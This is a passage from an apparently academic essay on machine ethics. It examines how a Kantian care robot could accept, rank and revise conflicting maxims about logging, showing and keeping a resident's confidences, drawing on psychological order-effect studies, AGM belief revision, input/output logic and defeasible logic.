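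This works only if the machine keeps every candidate it has considered, including the refused ones, and goes through the whole ranking again when a new one arrives. If it uses the ranking only to settle each conflict as it comes up, the order of arrival still matters. Suppose Quiet ranks above Rounds and Rounds above Desk. If they arrive in the order Desk, Rounds, Quiet, then Rounds displaces Desk, Quiet displaces Rounds, and the robot is left with only Quiet. If they arrive in the order Quiet, Rounds, Desk, the robot refuses Rounds and keeps both Quiet and Desk.

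Conflicts between maxims of equal rank are harder to resolve, and the same problem arises in law. A constitution overrides even a more recent statute. Moreso (2013), in *Consistencia mediante jerarquía*, argues that this ranking keeps a legal system consistent as long as the constitution is consistent. Two contradictory statutes together imply everything, including something contrary to the constitution, so they can't both enter the system. But the ranking doesn't determine which of them enters.

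Moreso illustrates this kind of indeterminacy with an example from T. Cornides. In one household, children may not have dinner without doing their homework, and may not watch television without having dinner. On a child's birthday, their mother permits television without homework. Her permission contradicts what the two rules jointly imply, that the children may not watch television without doing their homework, though it contradicts neither rule alone. The children can reasonably ask whether they may now have dinner without doing their homework or watch television without having dinner. In Brewka's terms, if the permission ranks highest and the two rules share the next rank, there are two preferred subtheories, one for each answer.

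A cautious machine could respond to ties by accepting only the maxims that appear in every preferred subtheory. That removes the arbitrariness, but it can reject too many maxims. If Log, Show and Confide share one level, each is missing from one of the three possible sets, so the machine accepts none of them.

A strict ranking avoids ties, but someone has to supply it. Ten maxims have 3,628,800 possible strict rankings, and whoever chooses one determines the robot's verdict in a hard case. If a programmer ranks the maxims in the order in which they came to mind, the result again depends on the order of arrival. A higher maxim also beats any number of lower ones. If Door ranks above the nine maxims it conflicts with, the robot always accepts Door and rejects all nine.

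### Order effects in people

Psychologists have tested whether order also affects people's moral judgements, often with the *trolley problem*, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing one death. In the Switch case, the bystander diverts the vehicle to a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, the bystander shoves someone into its path.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs like this in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. They also used pairs about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl, and pairs about acts and omissions, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one. The order effects were about the same size in all three groups. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the percentages who rated Switch and Push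 as morally equivalent:

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

Order also seemed to affect general principles, which are closer to what a Kantian machine stores. The philosophers then considered the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 62% endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. He suggests that they were rationalizing the judgements they had just made. People who have rated the two cases alike have less need for a principle that distinguishes them.

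Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider opposing arguments and different versions of the case. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from the good side of the scale to just past the neutral point. Push moved less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

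When Switch came first, 24% rated the two cases alike, compared with 45% when Push came first. Neither the enforced reflection nor philosophical training reduced the effect. Among professors specializing in ethics, the figures were 26% and 56%, though these also include a version with a trapdoor instead of a push. That shift is bigger than the one among other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

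The effect on principles did not reappear. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at similar rates whether Switch came first (59%) or second (62%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 of them were unfamiliar with the earlier research and tested in conditions close to those of 2012, which is too few for a proper comparison. The evidence that order changes judgements about cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes which principles people endorse.

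Later work supports the finding about cases. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tested 162 lay participants and found that they judged Switch less acceptable after Push, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.60), while their judgements of Push did not change. When the researchers replaced the victims with teacups and asked whether someone should break one to save five, order affected judgements of both cases. In one experiment with 333 people, they asked instead whether breaking the cup violated a household rule and found no order effect, although the paper also reports evidence that order can affect judgements about rules.

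Researchers disagree about what the experiments measure. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that a participant may learn something from the first case that reasonably changes the second judgement. Schwitzgebel thinks this is unlikely for experts, who would learn little from two short descriptions of familiar cases. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that the effects probably come from fleeting or uncertain reactions rather than the considered judgements on which philosophers try to build theories. In the 2015 study, however, participants who said their opinions had been stable beforehand showed order effects just as large. Rini replied in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that philosophers may not like to call their own views unstable, so self-reports are a poor way to identify people with settled views.

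The one-by-one procedure rejects whichever of the three care-robot maxims comes last. But people mostly keep their judgement of Push and adjust their judgement of Switch, which looks more like a ranking in which order mainly affects the weaker judgement. The experiments are poor support for building order dependence into a machine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat order dependence in people as a bias, and take its persistence among experts as a reason to trust expert judgements less.

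### The objection from contingency

Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity for every rational being, and that its basis can't lie in the circumstances people happen to be in. A set of accepted maxims that depends on the order in which they arrived seems to rest on such circumstances.

Two identical robots could work in the east and west wings of the care home with the same candidate maxims, background facts and logic, but the east robot considers Confide first and the west robot considers it last. The east robot then keeps Ruth's secret, and the west robot reveals it. If keeping the secret is a duty, the west robot is wrong, and its only explanation is that it had already accepted Log and Show. That explanation has nothing to do with Ruth, her daughter or the value of keeping confidences, so neither Ruth nor her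 daughter has any reason to accept it as a moral justification.

A defender could reply that the universalization test shows only that a maxim is permissible, and that people's permissible commitments often depend on their histories. Someone who has promised to attend a wedding on Saturday has to decline a later invitation for the same day. If they had accepted the other invitation first, they would have to decline the wedding, and no Kantian would object.

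The wedding example works because the earlier promise gave the couple a claim. A maxim can mention such a promise, and everyone could follow the maxim "when I have promised someone a day, I will decline later invitations for it, in order to keep my word." The date a maxim entered a robot's memory usually gives nobody a claim. It might if the home had told families they could see the log and the families had come to rely on it, but then the home's assurance would be the reason for keeping Show, and the robot should have that assurance among its background facts. The defence therefore covers choices between permissible policies to which nobody has a claim, such as reading to Ruth or watering the plants in a free hour. It doesn't cover cases where one of the conflicting maxims is a duty.

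### Batches, kinds of duty and provisional acceptance

One possible fix is to judge candidate maxims in batches. No maxim in a batch comes first, so the machine can compare the maximal consistent subsets directly, but it still has to choose one. Choosing the largest seems sensible in the case of Door, where it keeps nine maxims instead of one, but it doesn't settle the case of Log, Show and Confide, where all three subsets have two members. Counting maxims is also easy to manipulate. A programmer who wants the machine to accept Show can split it into one maxim for requests made in the morning and another for requests made in the afternoon, so that it counts twice.

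Order still matters between batches. If Log and Show are in Monday's batch and Confide is in Tuesday's, the robot refuses Confide as before, unless it reopens Monday's decision. Reopening every earlier decision can take a lot of computation. Forty maxims that form twenty separate conflicting pairs have 2²⁰ maximal consistent subsets, which is over a million.

Another repair is to rank maxims by kind of duty, which would at least give the ranking a Kantian source. Kant distinguished *perfect* duties, such as not making false promises, from *imperfect* duties, such as helping others, which leave some choice about when and how much to do. A programmer could put maxims required by perfect duties at the top, those that serve imperfect duties below them, and merely permissible maxims at the bottom.

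If the robot has told Ruth that it will keep her secret, Confide belongs on the top level, like keeping any other promise. Log and Show might both be ordinary good practice and share a lower level. The robot then accepts Confide whenever it arrives, which answers the objection about the two wings. The robot still has to choose between Log and Show, and the ranking does not help it do so. If the home has also promised families access to the log, Show joins Confide on the top level, the two are consistent, and the robot refuses Log. These results depend on what people have promised each other, which is a much better basis than when each maxim arrived.

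However, three levels will leave many ties, and two perfect duties can appear to conflict. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant denied that duties can conflict, but he allowed that their grounds can, and held that the stronger ground then prevails. A machine would need a way to measure the strength of a ground, and Kant did not provide one that a programmer could use.

The machine could also treat every acceptance and refusal as provisional. This fits a distinction Kantians can accept between the moral law, which doesn't change, and someone's understanding of it, which may be incomplete. On this view, a machine that hasn't yet considered Confide is like a person who hasn't yet thought about confidentiality, and the order in which it considers maxims affects only what it has worked out so far.

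A robot that accepts maxims provisionally and revises its accepted set at every step can still end up with a different set for each order, as Quiet, Rounds and Desk show. To remove this dependence on order, the robot also has to keep the refused candidates and use a rule that depends only on which candidates it has seen. With a strict ranking, two robots that have seen the same candidates will then always have the same accepted set, even if one revised its set more often.

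They may still have acted differently in the meantime. A machine can restore a deleted maxim, but it can't undo what it did while the maxim was missing. If Confide arrives on Tuesday and outranks Show, the robot will keep Ruth's next secret, but it may already have let her daughter read about the pills on Monday.

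## Choosing which accepted maxims to give up

A robot that has accepted Log and Show must give up at least one of them to accept Confide. Powers took belief revision as his model. This theory, whose founders started from a question about laws, describes how to make such a change without losing more than necessary.

### The repeal of laws

If a legislature repeals a rule but keeps two others that together imply it, the repealed rule still follows from the code. The repeal has no effect until the legislature also removes one of those two. Logicians call this more thorough removal *derogation*, and it often has several possible results. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) showed in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* how a ranking of the norms in a code can single out one of these results.

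*Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Brazil with the same structure as the household rules about dinner and television. One rule makes Brasília the capital, another requires the federal administration to be in the capital, and a new rule puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The new code could keep at most one of the older rules. Likewise, a machine that accepts Confide could keep at most one of Log and Show.

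Peter Gärdenfors, who had been working on the logic of counterfactuals, joined Alchourrón and Makinson, and in 1985 the three published a general theory now known by their initials, AGM. It deals with ordinary statements rather than norms. But *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the three argued it also covers legal codes, where removing a belief corresponds to derogation and revising beliefs corresponds to amendment. Powers's proposal to apply belief revision to maxims therefore returns the theory to something close to its original subject.

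### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set T that is *closed* under logic, which means that it contains everything it implies. If Cn(X) stands for everything that a set X implies, then T = Cn(T). There are three ways to change T:

- *Expansion*, T + p, adds the statement p and whatever then follows, even if the result is contradictory. In symbols, T + p = Cn(T ∪ {p}).
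- *Contraction*, T ÷ p, removes enough from T that it no longer implies p.
- *Revision*, T * p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

The *Levi identity*, which takes its name from the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

T * p = (T ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise by p, the reasoner first gives up any commitment to "not p" and then adds p. The *Harper identity* conversely defines contraction in terms of revision: T ÷ p = T ∩ (T * ¬p).

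AGM does not prescribe one procedure for contraction. It sets conditions, or *postulates*, that any reasonable procedure should meet. The six basic ones are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | T ÷ p = Cn(T ÷ p) | The result contains everything it implies. |
| Inclusion | T ÷ p ⊆ T | Contraction adds nothing. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ T, then T ÷ p = T | If p is not in the set, nothing changes. |
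| Success | If p is not a logical truth, then p ∉ T ÷ p | The result no longer implies p. |
| Recovery | If p ∈ T, then T ⊆ (T ÷ p) + p | Putting p back restores everything lost. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then T ÷ p = T ÷ q | The wording of p makes no difference. |

Two further postulates cover removing "p and q". Anything that survives removing p and also survives removing q must survive removing "p and q". If removing "p and q" takes away p, then everything that survives that removal must also survive removing p.

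Revision has matching postulates. The new statement is always in the result (success), and the result is consistent unless the new statement contradicts itself. If the new statement conflicts with nothing in T, revision is the same as expansion. A machine that follows AGM therefore differs from the one-by-one procedure only when a candidate conflicts with T.

### Making room for Confide

To apply the theory to the care robot, let L, S and C be the statements that the robot follows Log, Show and Confide in every case that arises. The background facts K include cases like Ruth's, so they imply that L, S and C are not all true. The robot holds K fixed, and "implies" here means "implies together with K". Since the robot has accepted L and S, it is committed to ¬C and must contract by ¬C before it can add C.

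A *remainder* is a part of the set that does not imply the unwanted statement and would imply it if it were any larger. If the robot stores its maxims as the list {L, S}, there are two remainders, {L} and {S}. The AGM authors studied three ways of using remainders:

- *Maxichoice* contraction keeps one remainder.
- *Full meet* contraction keeps only what all the remainders have in common.
- *Partial meet* contraction selects the best remainders and keeps what those have in common.

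The extreme cases of partial meet are maxichoice, which selects one remainder, and full meet, which selects all of them. The central theorem of the 1985 paper is that an operation on closed sets satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

With only two remainders on the list, partial meet offers nothing new. The closed set is more complicated. Even with three letters, T contains 64 statements that differ in meaning given K, and it has three remainders:

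- One contains L and "exactly one of S and C is true".
- One contains S and "exactly one of L and C is true".
- One contains neither L nor S, but does contain "L is true if and only if S is" and "exactly one of L and C is true".

The last of these gives up both maxims. It still counts as a remainder because it keeps a statement linking them, which nobody proposed as a maxim and which is in T only because the robot accepted both. After the robot adds Confide, the methods give these results:

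| Method | Starting from the list | Starting from the closed set |
|---|---|---|
| Maxichoice | Confide with Log, or Confide with Show | The same two, or Confide with neither |
| Full meet | Confide alone | Confide alone |
| Partial meet, selecting the remainders that contain L or S | Confide alone | Confide and exactly one of Log and Show, without settling which |

Full meet revision discards more than the table suggests. Suppose the robot has also accepted a maxim of watering the plants. On the list, both remainders contain this maxim, so the robot keeps it. On the closed set, whenever there is a conflict, full meet revision discards everything except the new statement and its consequences, so the robot loses the watering maxim even though the conflict is about the log. The partial meet result has a different fault. It commits the robot to exactly one of Log and Show, but not to either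 in particular, so the robot doesn't know whether to write down the next remark it hears.

All the results for the closed set satisfy the basic postulates, so the robot can't use the postulates to choose among them. Maranhão and colleagues consider this an advantage in a model of law. They think such a model should show the options, because lawyers disagree about what a repeal leaves in force. The options alone are less useful to the robot, because Ruth's daughter is waiting for an answer.

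Sometimes the facts reduce the options. Suppose Ruth confided in the robot on Monday, the robot logged the remark, and Confide is introduced on Tuesday. If the robot drops Log and keeps Show, it will still have to show the daughter Monday's entry, which Confide forbids. Show conflicts with Confide even without Log, because the background facts include that entry and the robot can't withhold it from someone who sees the log. The only remainder on the list is then {L}, so the robot has to give up Show.

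### Ranking maxims by entrenchment

When the facts don't settle the matter, the usual answer is *entrenchment*, a ranking of how reluctantly the reasoner gives up each statement. Gärdenfors developed the idea in *Knowledge in Flux*. Powers cites that book, so he may have had something like entrenchment in mind, though his abstract does not mention it.

An entrenchment ranking covers every statement in the language. If p implies q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q and keep p. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Statements outside T rank lowest, and logical truths rank highest. When the reasoner contracts by p, a statement q in T survives if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved in 1988 that these rankings generate exactly the contractions that satisfy all eight postulates.

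Show implies that the robot will show Ruth's daughter the log when she asks, so under the first condition Show can never be more entrenched than this one application of it. This is awkward for a Kantian, who would expect the general maxim to be the more basic of the two. It isn't a contradiction, because entrenchment measures the order in which a reasoner gives up commitments, and people do sometimes abandon a general principle while keeping one of its applications. So a programmer can't derive an entrenchment ranking from which maxims justify which.

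If the list of maxims is finite, it is enough to rank the maxims themselves and apply Brewka's method with the new maxim at the top. If Log ranks above Show, the robot ends up with Confide and Log.

Lawyers traditionally use three criteria for such rankings. A rule from a higher authority takes priority over one from a lower authority, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. Maranhão and colleagues note that authority overrides the other two criteria, which can conflict with each other. In their example, a new statute lets companies that run federal roads use the margins commercially, while an older rule gives electricity companies the right to lay their networks there. The road company can cite the later date of its rule. The electricity company can reply that its rule is more specific, but a lawyer could argue the opposite, since the statute deals specifically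 with privately operated roads.

None of these criteria helps much with the care robot. All three maxims may come from the same programmer. Confide covers a special case of Log, which is a reason to prefer it to Log but doesn't help in choosing between Log and Show. Ranking the maxims by date of acceptance would make the result depend on the order in which they were accepted, which a ranking was supposed to prevent.

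Ranking perfect duties above imperfect ones could also serve as an entrenchment ranking, though it would leave the same tie between Log and Show. Kant did not propose the distinction as a rule for discarding maxims, so using it this way needs its own defence.

Kant's remark that the stronger ground of obligation prevails, at 6:224 in the standard edition of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, is better suited to deciding a case than to ranking accepted maxims for removal. It concerns what an agent ought to do when two grounds of obligation conflict. The weaker ground produces no duty on that occasion, but it can still produce one on others. Contraction would delete Show altogether, so every family in the home would lose access because of Ruth's secret.

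### Whether a conflict requires deletion at all

Legal logicians have argued about the same distinction. *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?* (Maranhão, 2006) describes a disagreement between Alchourrón and Risto Hilpinen over two norms: murderers ought to be punished, and minors ought not to be. The norms conflict only if a minor commits murder. Hilpinen thought a legal system could keep both, since they give consistent answers in normal cases. Alchourrón replied that a system can't guide conduct if it requires both an act and its omission given facts that are true. He thought somebody had to change the conditions of the norms, and that choosing the change was a matter of decision rather than logic.

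Each position has some merit for the care robot. Alchourrón is right that the robot can't follow all three maxims when Ruth's daughter asks for the log. But on most days no family asks about a confidence, and deleting Show would sacrifice a lot to resolve a rare case. AGM contraction on a list can only delete whole maxims, so it is poorly suited to conflicts of this kind. Families would lose less under Alchourrón's own remedy, which is to change a norm's conditions.

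Another possibility is to keep the conflicting maxims and use a ranking when drawing conclusions from them. Alchourrón and Makinson studied this in 1981 under the name "delivery" and found that, for a finite, contradictory code, it is exactly as powerful as derogating and then selecting a remainder.

Of Powers's three views, the commonsense view uses non-monotonic logic and the coherence view uses belief revision. Stolpe (2010), in *Norm-system revision*, calls theory revision and non-monotonic inference "two sides of the same coin". One can be turned into the other by fixing a theory T and counting q as a defeasible consequence of p whenever q is in T * p, the result of revising T by p. The mathematics of the two views therefore overlaps much more than Powers's division suggests.

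Alchourrón nevertheless distrusted non-monotonic logic because, according to Maranhão, he thought it disguised a change of premises as an inference. Hiding the change would also make a robot harder to inspect. If the robot removes Show from its accepted set, an inspector can see that the maxim is gone. But if a default rule blocks Show when a confidence is involved, the stored list stays the same, and the inspector has to run the case to find out what the robot will do.

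### Lists, closed sets and recovery

A program can't store a closed set in full, because any statement has infinitely many consequences. Instead, it stores a finite list and works out consequences as needed. But contraction can give different results on two lists with the same consequences.

Suppose one robot's list contains only Show, while another's contains Show and a separate maxim of showing Ruth's daughter the log when she asks. The separate maxim is redundant while the robot holds Show. But if both robots give up Show, only the second still has a maxim of showing the daughter the log. AGM's closed sets don't record this difference. Maranhão and colleagues make the same point about statutes, where adding a redundant rule changes no present obligation but can change the effect of a later amendment. The list seems the better model for maxims, because somebody may have had a separate reason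 for promising the daughter access.

*Kernel contraction*, a method Sven Ove Hansson developed for lists, finds every minimal group of maxims that implies the unwanted statement and removes at least one member of each. For Confide, the only such group is Log and Show together. Door, the maxim of staying outside closed doors, is harder to admit. If the robot has already accepted the nine maxims that sometimes require it to enter, each of the nine is a group by itself, and the robot has to delete them all to admit Door.

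Lists also avoid the recovery postulate, which logicians have disputed more than almost any other part of AGM. Suppose the robot's maxims are in a closed set, and the home finds that Ruth's daughter has been posting log entries online. The home tells the robot to drop its commitment to show her the log. Show implies that commitment, so the robot must give up Show too. A year later, a court orders the home to give the daughter access, and the robot adds that one commitment back. The recovery postulate then requires it to restore Show as well, for every family in the building.

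The robot follows Show again, though nobody decided that it should, because the closed set kept the statement "if I show the daughter the log, I follow Show". That statement was true when the robot followed both, and it remained unnoticed after the contraction. With a list instead of a closed set, the robot regains only what the court ordered. This example adapts a standard objection to recovery about beliefs. The objection seems at least as strong for maxims, since a commitment can return for a reason unrelated to the original one.

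A machine can drop the recovery postulate without much loss. Maranhão and colleagues report a proof that the Levi identity produces revision that meets all the basic postulates even if contraction does not satisfy recovery. Recovery matters only if the machine will sometimes remove a maxim without adding another.

### Refusing the newcomer

AGM revision always accepts the new statement and uses its entrenchment ranking only to choose which old ones to give up. If a care robot has accepted a maxim of telling families the truth, and someone proposes a maxim of telling them that all is well so that they won't visit, AGM revision accepts the maxim of lying and drops the truthful one, however entrenched it is.

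Tamargo and colleagues observe that this success postulate is reasonable for enforcing a new norm but leads to irrational behaviour with beliefs, since people should sometimes disbelieve what they hear. A legislature has the authority to replace its own laws, but a candidate maxim comes with no such authority, particularly if the machine generated it. A Kantian would also deny that an order from the programmer is by itself a moral reason to accept the maxim.

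Several logicians have therefore designed revision operations that let a reasoner reject a new statement. In *screened revision*, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the reasoner protects a core of statements. If the new statement is consistent with the core, the reasoner accepts it and gives up only statements outside the core; otherwise, the reasoner changes nothing. In *credibility-limited revision*, which Hansson and colleagues published in 2001, the reasoner accepts a new statement only if it belongs to a set of credible statements, and otherwise ignores it.

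Screened revision includes both earlier procedures as special cases. If the core is the whole accepted set, the machine rejects every candidate that conflicts with that set, as in the one-by-one coherence test. If the core is empty, the machine admits every candidate that is consistent with the background facts, as in AGM. A programmer can also choose a core between these extremes. For example, if the core contains the maxim of answering call bells, the robot rejects Door even if Door arrives last, but it can still give up less important maxims for a better candidate.

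For a Kantian machine, another obvious test of a candidate maxim's credibility is whether it passes the universalization test. The machine would then refuse the lie to families regardless of which maxims it had already accepted. This proposal sets the order in which the machine applies the universalization test and belief revision, which Powers's abstract does not specify.

A credibility test is not enough on its own. A maxim of polishing the trolleys every afternoon is universalizable, so if it conflicts with answering call bells, a machine that checked only credibility would accept the polishing maxim and delete the one about call bells. The machine needs a credibility test to keep out maxims that are wrong in themselves, and a core to stop harmless new maxims from displacing duties. Choosing the core raises the same question as choosing an entrenchment ranking, but is easier because the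 programmer only has to divide the maxims into two groups.

### Revising more than once

The basic AGM postulates cover a single change, so they constrain the new set of beliefs but not the new ranking, which the machine will need for the next candidate maxim. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this with four postulates for repeated revision, which apply to a reasoner's beliefs together with the ranking.

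Two of the postulates describe when a later revision cancels an earlier one. If p implies or contradicts q, then revising by q and then by p gives the same beliefs as revising by p alone. The other two postulates cover what happens to q itself. If q would be in the set after revising by p alone, it is also there when the reasoner accepts q first and then revises by p. If revising by p alone would not lead the reasoner to reject q, then accepting q beforehand doesn't change that.

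The postulate about contradiction repairs one of the losses caused by simple replacement. When the night-duty maxims arrive in the order Quiet, Rounds, Desk, simple replacement leaves the robot with Desk alone. Because Desk contradicts Rounds, Darwiche and Pearl's postulate requires the result to be the same as if Rounds had never arrived. Quiet and Desk are compatible, so the robot ends up with both.

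To do this, the robot has to store a ranking along with its accepted maxims. The ranking records what it would return to if it gave up Rounds. Even then, its final set depends on the order in which the maxims arrive, because the robot always accepts the newest one. If Rounds arrives last, the robot keeps Rounds and gives up the other two.

The same postulate can also make the robot give up too much. Suppose someone submits Rounds and the watering of plants as a single package, then submits Desk. Desk contradicts the package, so the robot must return to its state before the package, and it loses the maxim about watering plants. It would have kept that maxim if it had received it earlier and separately. Logicians have raised this objection about beliefs. To avoid the problem, a programmer should submit maxims individually.

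### The cost of revision

Revision requires more computation than checking consistency, because the machine has to determine both whether there is a conflict and which maxims to give up. The number of remainders can grow as quickly as the number of maximal consistent subsets, so a machine with forty maxims may have to compare over a million remainders.

The machine may need to check whether a conclusion follows no matter which remainder it keeps. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that in propositional logic this problem is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, one level above NP and co-NP. As far as anyone knows, even a program that could check consistency instantly would need exponentially many checks in the worst cases.

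Strictly ranking the accepted maxims is morally contentious, but it makes choosing which to give up much easier. The machine adds the new maxim, then tests the old ones one at a time in order of rank, so a hundred maxims take at most a hundred consistency checks. Each check can still be difficult, and in first-order logic there is no general method for completing one.

### Maxims without truth values

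All of this treats maxims as statements that can be true or false. "When a resident says something to me, I will enter it in the log" expresses a commitment, and it is odd to call a commitment true. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen raised this problem for norms in 1937. Logic defines "and", "not" and "implies" by their effect on truth, so it isn't clear what these words mean when applied to norms.

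Stolpe allows that some moral norms may be true, as moral realists believe. But he thinks it would take an ingenious argument to show any truth in Norway's Sunday closing rule for shops, which is simply a decision by the authorities. The rule exempts shops that mainly sell groceries and have under a hundred square metres of sales area.

One reply is to reason about statements such as "Norwegian law contains this rule", which are true or false. Stolpe argues that this is either trivial or circular. If the law is just a list of rules, the statements only restate the list. If the law also contains whatever the list implies, we must already know which norms imply which.

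His argument applies to the calculation with L, S and C. Those letters stood for statements about which maxims the robot follows, and such statements do have truth values. But there was a conflict only because the background facts already implied that the three statements could not all be true. The calculation showed how to respond to the clash between Log, Show and Confide, but not how a machine would discover it.

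*Input/output logic*, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, takes a different approach. A norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that in situation a, x is required. The pair is not a sentence and has no truth value. Ordinary logic is used only on the situations that go in and the requirements that come out. For a set of norms G and a situation a, the simplest version defines the output as:

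out(G, a) = Cn(G(Cn(a)))

The machine first works out everything that follows from a. It then finds every norm in G whose condition is among those consequences and collects what these norms require. Finally, it works out everything that follows from those requirements.

Log becomes (said, logged), Show becomes (asked, shown), and Confide becomes (confided, not seen). The background facts are that anything confided is also said, and that someone sees a remark if it is logged and the log is shown. Suppose Ruth confides a remark and her daughter asks for the log. All three conditions hold, so the output contains "logged", "shown" and "not seen", which are contradictory given the second background fact. If the daughter asks but Ruth has confided nothing, the output is consistent.

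This method avoids two problems that arose in testing maxims. The first is that Olson's logic misses a three-way clash because it can't combine things that an agent wills separately. Input/output logic can combine them, since it has a rule for inferring (a, x and y) from (a, x) and (a, y). The second is that a machine using ordinary conditionals could reason backwards from a conflict of requirements to a claim about the situation, and so conclude that no resident ever falls during a fire alarm. Input/output logic doesn't permit that inference.

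The machine still has to test the right situations. Maranhão and colleagues count a set of norms as consistent if no individual norm's condition leads to a contradictory output. Log, Show and Confide pass that test because "said", "asked" and "confided" each produce no contradiction alone. The conflict appears only when "asked" and "confided" are both true.

The pairs also leave out a maxim's purpose, which the universalization test needs. A Kantian machine would have to store the circumstances, act and purpose together, use all three in the universalization test, and pass only the circumstances and act to the input/output logic.

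### Which AGM results survive for norms

Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016), in *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, rewrote the AGM postulates for sets of such pairs. As Maranhão and colleagues summarize the results, the first five contraction postulates can't all hold for the simple version of the logic above, or for *reusable* output, where the machine can feed requirements back in as further inputs. They can all hold for *basic* output, which adds reasoning by cases to the simple version, so if x is required in situation a and also in situation b, it is required in "a or b".

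The trouble comes from recovery, as Log illustrates. Suppose the robot gives up the requirement to log confided remarks. It must also give up Log, which implies that requirement. If it later restores the requirement, then under recovery Log must return too. But in the simple logic, a norm about confided remarks has no effect on remarks a resident makes openly, so restoring it doesn't bring Log back. With reasoning by cases, the robot can have kept a norm for open remarks, which together with the restored norm covers every remark.

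AGM's account of revision carries over to maxims better than its account of contraction. Boella and colleagues proved that a contraction satisfying every basic postulate except recovery yields, through the Levi identity, a revision that satisfies all six basic revision postulates. The corresponding principle for deriving contraction from revision fails for simple and reusable output. So a machine that only replaces maxims can rely on most of AGM, but one that also needs to withdraw them can't assume that contraction and revision are related as they are for beliefs.

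Stolpe defined his own versions of the operations for the simple logic and called them *derogation* and *amendment*. He criticized an earlier version of Boella and colleagues' work for listing postulates without a construction to show whether they were the right ones. His derogation selects among remainders, as partial meet contraction does, and he defines amendment from it by the Levi identity. Maranhão and colleagues report that in his system each operation determines the other through the Levi and Harper identities. This link fails in the simple logic under the postulates of Boella and colleagues, so whether it holds evidently depends on how one defines the operations.

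Removing norms is simpler when the list is finite. Maranhão and colleagues adapt Hansson's kernel contraction to input/output logic and find that his characterization of it carries over easily. It requires success and inclusion but not recovery, and it allows a norm to be removed only if that norm helps derive the unwanted one. This is probably the best existing foundation for removing maxims from an accepted set, although someone else still has to choose which maxim to remove.

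Maranhão and colleagues also distinguish norms, which require something, from definitions, which say what counts as what. In Brazil, police need a search order to examine property and an interception order to read communications. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice treated messages stored on a phone as communications, and in 2016 it treated them as stored data, which counts as property. Both decisions removed the conflict between the two rules by changing a definition rather than either rule.

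The care robot could do something similar. If a remark made in confidence no longer counted as something a resident says to it, Log would not apply to Ruth's remark, and the robot could keep all three maxims. But the robot would have to treat one of its background facts as open to revision, and a machine that can redefine its terms can escape almost any duty. Karli, for example, could call her false promise an optimistic forecast. A new definition also affects every other maxim that uses the term. If the robot has a maxim to call a nurse when a resident says they are in pain, it would no longer call one for a resident who mentions the pain in confidence.

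## Narrowing an accepted maxim instead of deleting it

The care home can often keep a maxim by writing an exception into it. Show might become "when a resident's family asks for the log, I will show them everything except what the resident told me in confidence, in order to keep them informed." Ruth's daughter can then read about her mother's meals and sleep but not about the pills. Families whose relatives have confided nothing see as much as before. Log and Confide stay as they are.

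The exception depends partly on how the log is kept. Until now the robot has assumed that anyone who sees the log sees every entry. If the log is a bound notebook, that remains true, and the robot can only keep the whole book from Ruth's daughter. The robot can show her the other entries only if the home lets it print a copy without the confided ones.

Somebody also has to decide which maxim gets the exception. If Log gets it, the robot doesn't record confided remarks, and the night nurse won't find out about the pills either. If Confide gets it, the robot keeps a secret unless the family asks for the log, and the daughter reads everything. Narrowing a maxim gives up less than deleting it, but the robot still has to choose which of the three to change.

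### Exceptions and priorities

The home could instead leave the wording of all three maxims alone and rank Confide above Show. *Defeasible Logic*, a non-monotonic logic that Donald Nute introduced in the 1980s, supports this kind of ranking. A program in it has facts, rules and a *superiority relation*, which lists which rules override others. When two rules with opposite conclusions apply and neither overrides the other, the program draws neither conclusion. Show supports showing the entry about the pills and Confide supports withholding it, so without a ranking the robot reaches no verdict. If Confide ranks above Show, the robot withholds the entry.

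An exception and a priority give different results when the robot lacks information. Suppose an entry carries no note about whether the resident spoke in confidence. If Show includes the condition "and the resident did not say it in confidence", the robot can't establish that condition, so it can't conclude that it should show the entry. If Show has no such condition and Confide outranks it, the robot shows the entry, because Confide applies only when the robot can establish that the remark was confidential. This follows from the proof rules of Defeasible Logic. A household that worries most about privacy should therefore write the condition into Show.

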